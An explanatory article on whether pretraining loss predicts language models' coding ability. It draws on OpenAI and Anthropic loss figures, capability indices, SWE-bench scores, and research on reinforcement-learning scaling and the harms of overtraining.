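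So the curve relating compute to loss has probably shifted. A better architecture could shift it, as could more code in the training data, because loss on code depends heavily on the pretraining corpus. Raschka expects some future gains may come from work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. He would also like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, a version OpenAI has not provided.

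According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. Some of those models were the most capable available at the time. Anthropic thinks algorithms have improved so quickly that total training compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's ability than its loss. If so, a scaling law fitted to one generation of models would underestimate the next, even if it described its own generation perfectly.

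If lower loss led directly to higher scores, scores should also have started rising faster in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and METR has a similar index, MCI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reports METR's finding that neither index has a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss.

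The ECI did speed up, but earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts that is still running, points out that OpenAI's best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in mid to late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Anthropic's best score sped up by a similar factor in late 2025.

| Company | When the capability index sped up | When pretraining loss sped up |
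|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mid to late 2024 | Early 2026 |
| Anthropic | Late 2025 | 2026, less clearly |

OpenAI's scores therefore began improving faster while its loss was nearly flat. When its loss later began falling faster, the scores kept improving at the same rate. nostalgebraist suggests that the break in Anthropic's trend may be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. Many people attribute the break instead to AI agents helping with AI research.

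Three METR researchers proposed an explanation for the mismatch in a note on December 5. They think models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Neither index limits how much a model can write. If models get better at using extra tokens, their scores could rise while the base model's loss hardly changes, and slower improvement could hide the benefit of a lower loss. METR describes its notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, and nobody has tested this hypothesis yet.

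Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of four measures. The exception came from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits. If so, how fast coding ability appears to improve depends on how closely the test resembles the conditions of post-training.

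The index scores also give a rough idea of how much the gain in ability for a given drop in loss can vary. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss is 0.028 lower. At that rate, the 0.141 drop in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50 points. The score actually rose by 27, from 149 to 176.4, and that includes any gain from better post-training.

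### Doubts about the loss figures

Some of the mismatch could come from the losses themselves. thezvi notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually splits text into fewer tokens. If it used 3 percent fewer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.877 in the older tokens. The apparent standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-4o would then be an improvement, and a larger one than from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. But a tokenizer change in 2024 could not by itself explain a sharp fall in 2026.

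OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out code sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out. Because every model predicts the same code, comparisons between models are less noisy than the sample size might suggest. But the sample could still overrepresent one kind of code, such as code that uses a library newer training data cover well.

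These numbers cannot be compared across laboratories because each company measures loss on its own data in its own units. Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 down to 0.225, far below OpenAI's, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

A developer could also make changes that raise the measured loss without making the model weaker after reinforcement learning. Anthropic's examples include lowering the learning rate on a different schedule near the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, and formatting the test text differently from the training text. A scaling curve fitted before such a change would give wrong forecasts after it.

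### The same loss with very different scores

Anthropic's losses came with an argument against relying on loss alone, made by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now the company's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The immediate dispute is over policy, since Pachocki wants laboratories to consider limits based partly on loss and Kaplan thinks loss alone would be a poor basis for them.

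Kaplan compares models by their score on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, a general index, whereas SWE-bench Verified tests coding directly, on 500 real software issues. The last column below gives the SWE-bench Verified scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for the same models between October 2024 and April 2025. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024.

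| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 33.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 38.0% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 48.9% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 69.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 62.3% |

The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, but the last scores 29 percentage points higher on the benchmark than the first. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss changes by 0.002 and the score more than doubles. With 500 problems, the standard error of each score is about 2 percentage points, so noise cannot explain these gaps.

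GPT-4.5 is a counterexample to even the modest claim that models with lower pretraining loss rank higher on coding. It has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, yet it scores 31 points below o3 and 11 below o1. It does score about 5 points above GPT-4o, which has a higher loss and also lacks the long reasoning training that o1 and o3 received. This is weak support for the idea that loss still orders models when post-training is similar, because it comes from a single pair of models and the difference is not far above the noise.

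The general index understates some of the change in coding. Between Claude 3.5 and 3.6, the index rises by only 2.9 points, while the SWE-bench score rises by almost 16. Between 3.6 and 3.7, the index rises by 7.6 and the SWE-bench score by 13. Even an accurate forecast of overall capability would have missed how uneven the coding gains were.

Models with the same pretraining loss can differ at programming contests as well as at fixing bugs. The base models behind GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss on OpenAI's code. In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had a rating of 808 on the contest site Codeforces, higher than 11 percent of human competitors, while o1 had a rating of 1,673, higher than 89 percent.

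The SWE-bench figures are less uniform than they appear in the table. OpenAI reported 48.9 percent for o1 in one announcement and 41 percent in another. Anthropic reported a second score of 70.3 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from a setup that made several attempts at each issue, discarded those that broke existing tests and used a scoring model to pick among the rest. That setup added about 7 points with the same model and problems. The scores are also uncertain because the benchmark has faulty tests and leaked solutions, which later led OpenAI to abandon it. Contamination could account for part of a rise from one model to the next, but that would not make loss a better predictor of the scores, because loss would not have predicted the effect of contamination either.

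In Raschka's account, which fits these numbers, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools) lets the model apply it. A benchmark score depends on all three, but loss measures only the first. He still finds it striking how well OpenAI's losses match his impression of how the models perform in practice.

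Over a longer period, loss and ability do move together. Here are Anthropic's figures for 2026:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1, August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5, September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
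| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In 20 of the 21 pairs of models, the one with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is the August internal model, which scores below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. But the models' dates predict the order of their scores about equally well. Pretraining loss and post-training both improved over the same months, so we can't tell from these seven models how much each contributed to the scores.

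Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast ECI scores rise over time among open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity. They rose 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. At that rate, if the best open-weight models gain 10 points in a year, a new model would score about 5 points higher than a year-old one whose base model has the same perplexity.

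Ivanov got much the same result whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data, which makes it less likely that the link is weak because loss was measured on the wrong text. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, and the ECI covers much more than code. Still, Ivanov's is the only one of these comparisons that quantifies improvement at fixed loss across many models.

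According to Faisal, Kaplan says that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. For code, this would mean that a developer who forecasts a base model's loss can roughly estimate the least the finished model will be able to do. How much more it can do depends on post-training.

### How reinforcement learning raises pass rates

In reinforcement learning on code, the model writes programs that are run against tests, and training makes the choices that led to passing programs more likely. Pretraining raises the probability of each next token in human-written text. The two can favor different changes to the model, because most of the tokens in a file have little to do with whether the program works.

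Suppose a base model picks a correct algorithm on 10 percent of its attempts at a problem. If further training multiplies the odds of a correct choice by 20, the model picks one 69 percent of the time. This change may involve only the few tokens that determine which algorithm the model writes. Even if the loss were measured again after this training, the improvement might not be visible in an average over thousands of ordinary tokens.

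A model with a modest pass@1 but a high pass@100 can improve a lot because reinforcement learning can make some of its occasional successes reliable, without the model needing to learn an entirely new ability.

Pretraining still matters because the base model has to succeed sometimes. In a common form of this training, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and learns from the differences between them. If every attempt fails, it learns nothing from that problem. The table shows how often all attempts fail in groups of 16.

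| Pass rate before training | All 16 attempts fail |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 17% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.002% |

A base model that raised the pass rate on hard problems from 0.5 to 5 percent would therefore increase the share of useful groups from 8 percent to more than half, even though its own pass@1 would still look poor. Pretraining differences that seem unimportant in the base model's score could matter a good deal for the score after reinforcement learning.

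### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Scores after reinforcement learning have their own scaling curves, plotted against the compute spent on that stage. The simplest is log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. Microsoft's 2026 report on its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 describes log-linear gains on code. Such gains cannot continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100 percent.

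Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

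An S-curve is hard to tell from a straight line near its middle. In the invented example below, a model starts at 20 percent and has a ceiling of 60 percent. The right-hand column extends a line drawn through the first and third scores.

| Compute (GPU-hours) | S-shaped curve | Log-linear line |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.1% |
| 3,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 60.9% |
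| 100,000 | 59.6% | 81.7% |

No one could choose between them from the first three rows alone, but by the last row they are 22 points apart. A report of log-linear gains is good evidence about the range of compute it covers, but little evidence about where the gains stop.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes. Some choices mostly changed how quickly the model approached its performance ceiling, while others changed the ceiling. A recipe that was ahead after a short run could therefore fall behind in a long one. For their preferred recipe, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and accurately forecast performance over the next 50,000.

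That forecast succeeded, but it covered only a doubling of compute within a single run. Most of the training problems were mathematical, with code in a smaller experiment, and the main score came from held-out problems of the same kind. Performance on a benchmark such as SWE-bench, where the model has to navigate a large project, may not follow the same curve.

A larger model overtook an 8-billion-parameter one using about a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and it had a higher ceiling. The base model therefore appears to affect both how fast the score rises and where it levels off. However, the two models differed in more than pretraining loss. Finding a formula that gives A and B as functions of the loss would require putting many base models through the same reinforcement learning, which would be expensive. The losses published by OpenAI and Anthropic can't replace that experiment,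 because both companies changed their post-training from one model to the next.

### When more pretraining hurts

In all these comparisons, better pretraining either helped the finished model or made little difference, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues found cases where it did harm in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and gave them the same kind of instruction tuning, which is training on examples of requests and good responses. After tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

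The base model had kept improving over those extra 700 billion tokens, and the harm appeared only after fine-tuning changed its parameters. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to parameter changes in general, including random noise. Fine-tuning is therefore more likely to damage what an extensively pretrained model has learned, and past some point the damage outweighs the benefit of the extra pretraining.

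This happened at an extreme ratio of roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter, but developers train small models well beyond the usual 20, so the result has some practical relevance. Smaller adjustments during fine-tuning can reduce the damage but can also leave the model less well adapted to its new task.

The evidence for code is indirect. The benchmarks for OLMo-1B mainly covered general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and Springer and colleagues fine-tuned on examples, not with reinforcement learning. Nobody has shown that the same reversal occurs in large coding models. But a developer choosing between two checkpoints of a small, heavily trained model would be unwise to pick the one with the lower loss without first fine-tuning both and running the code they write.
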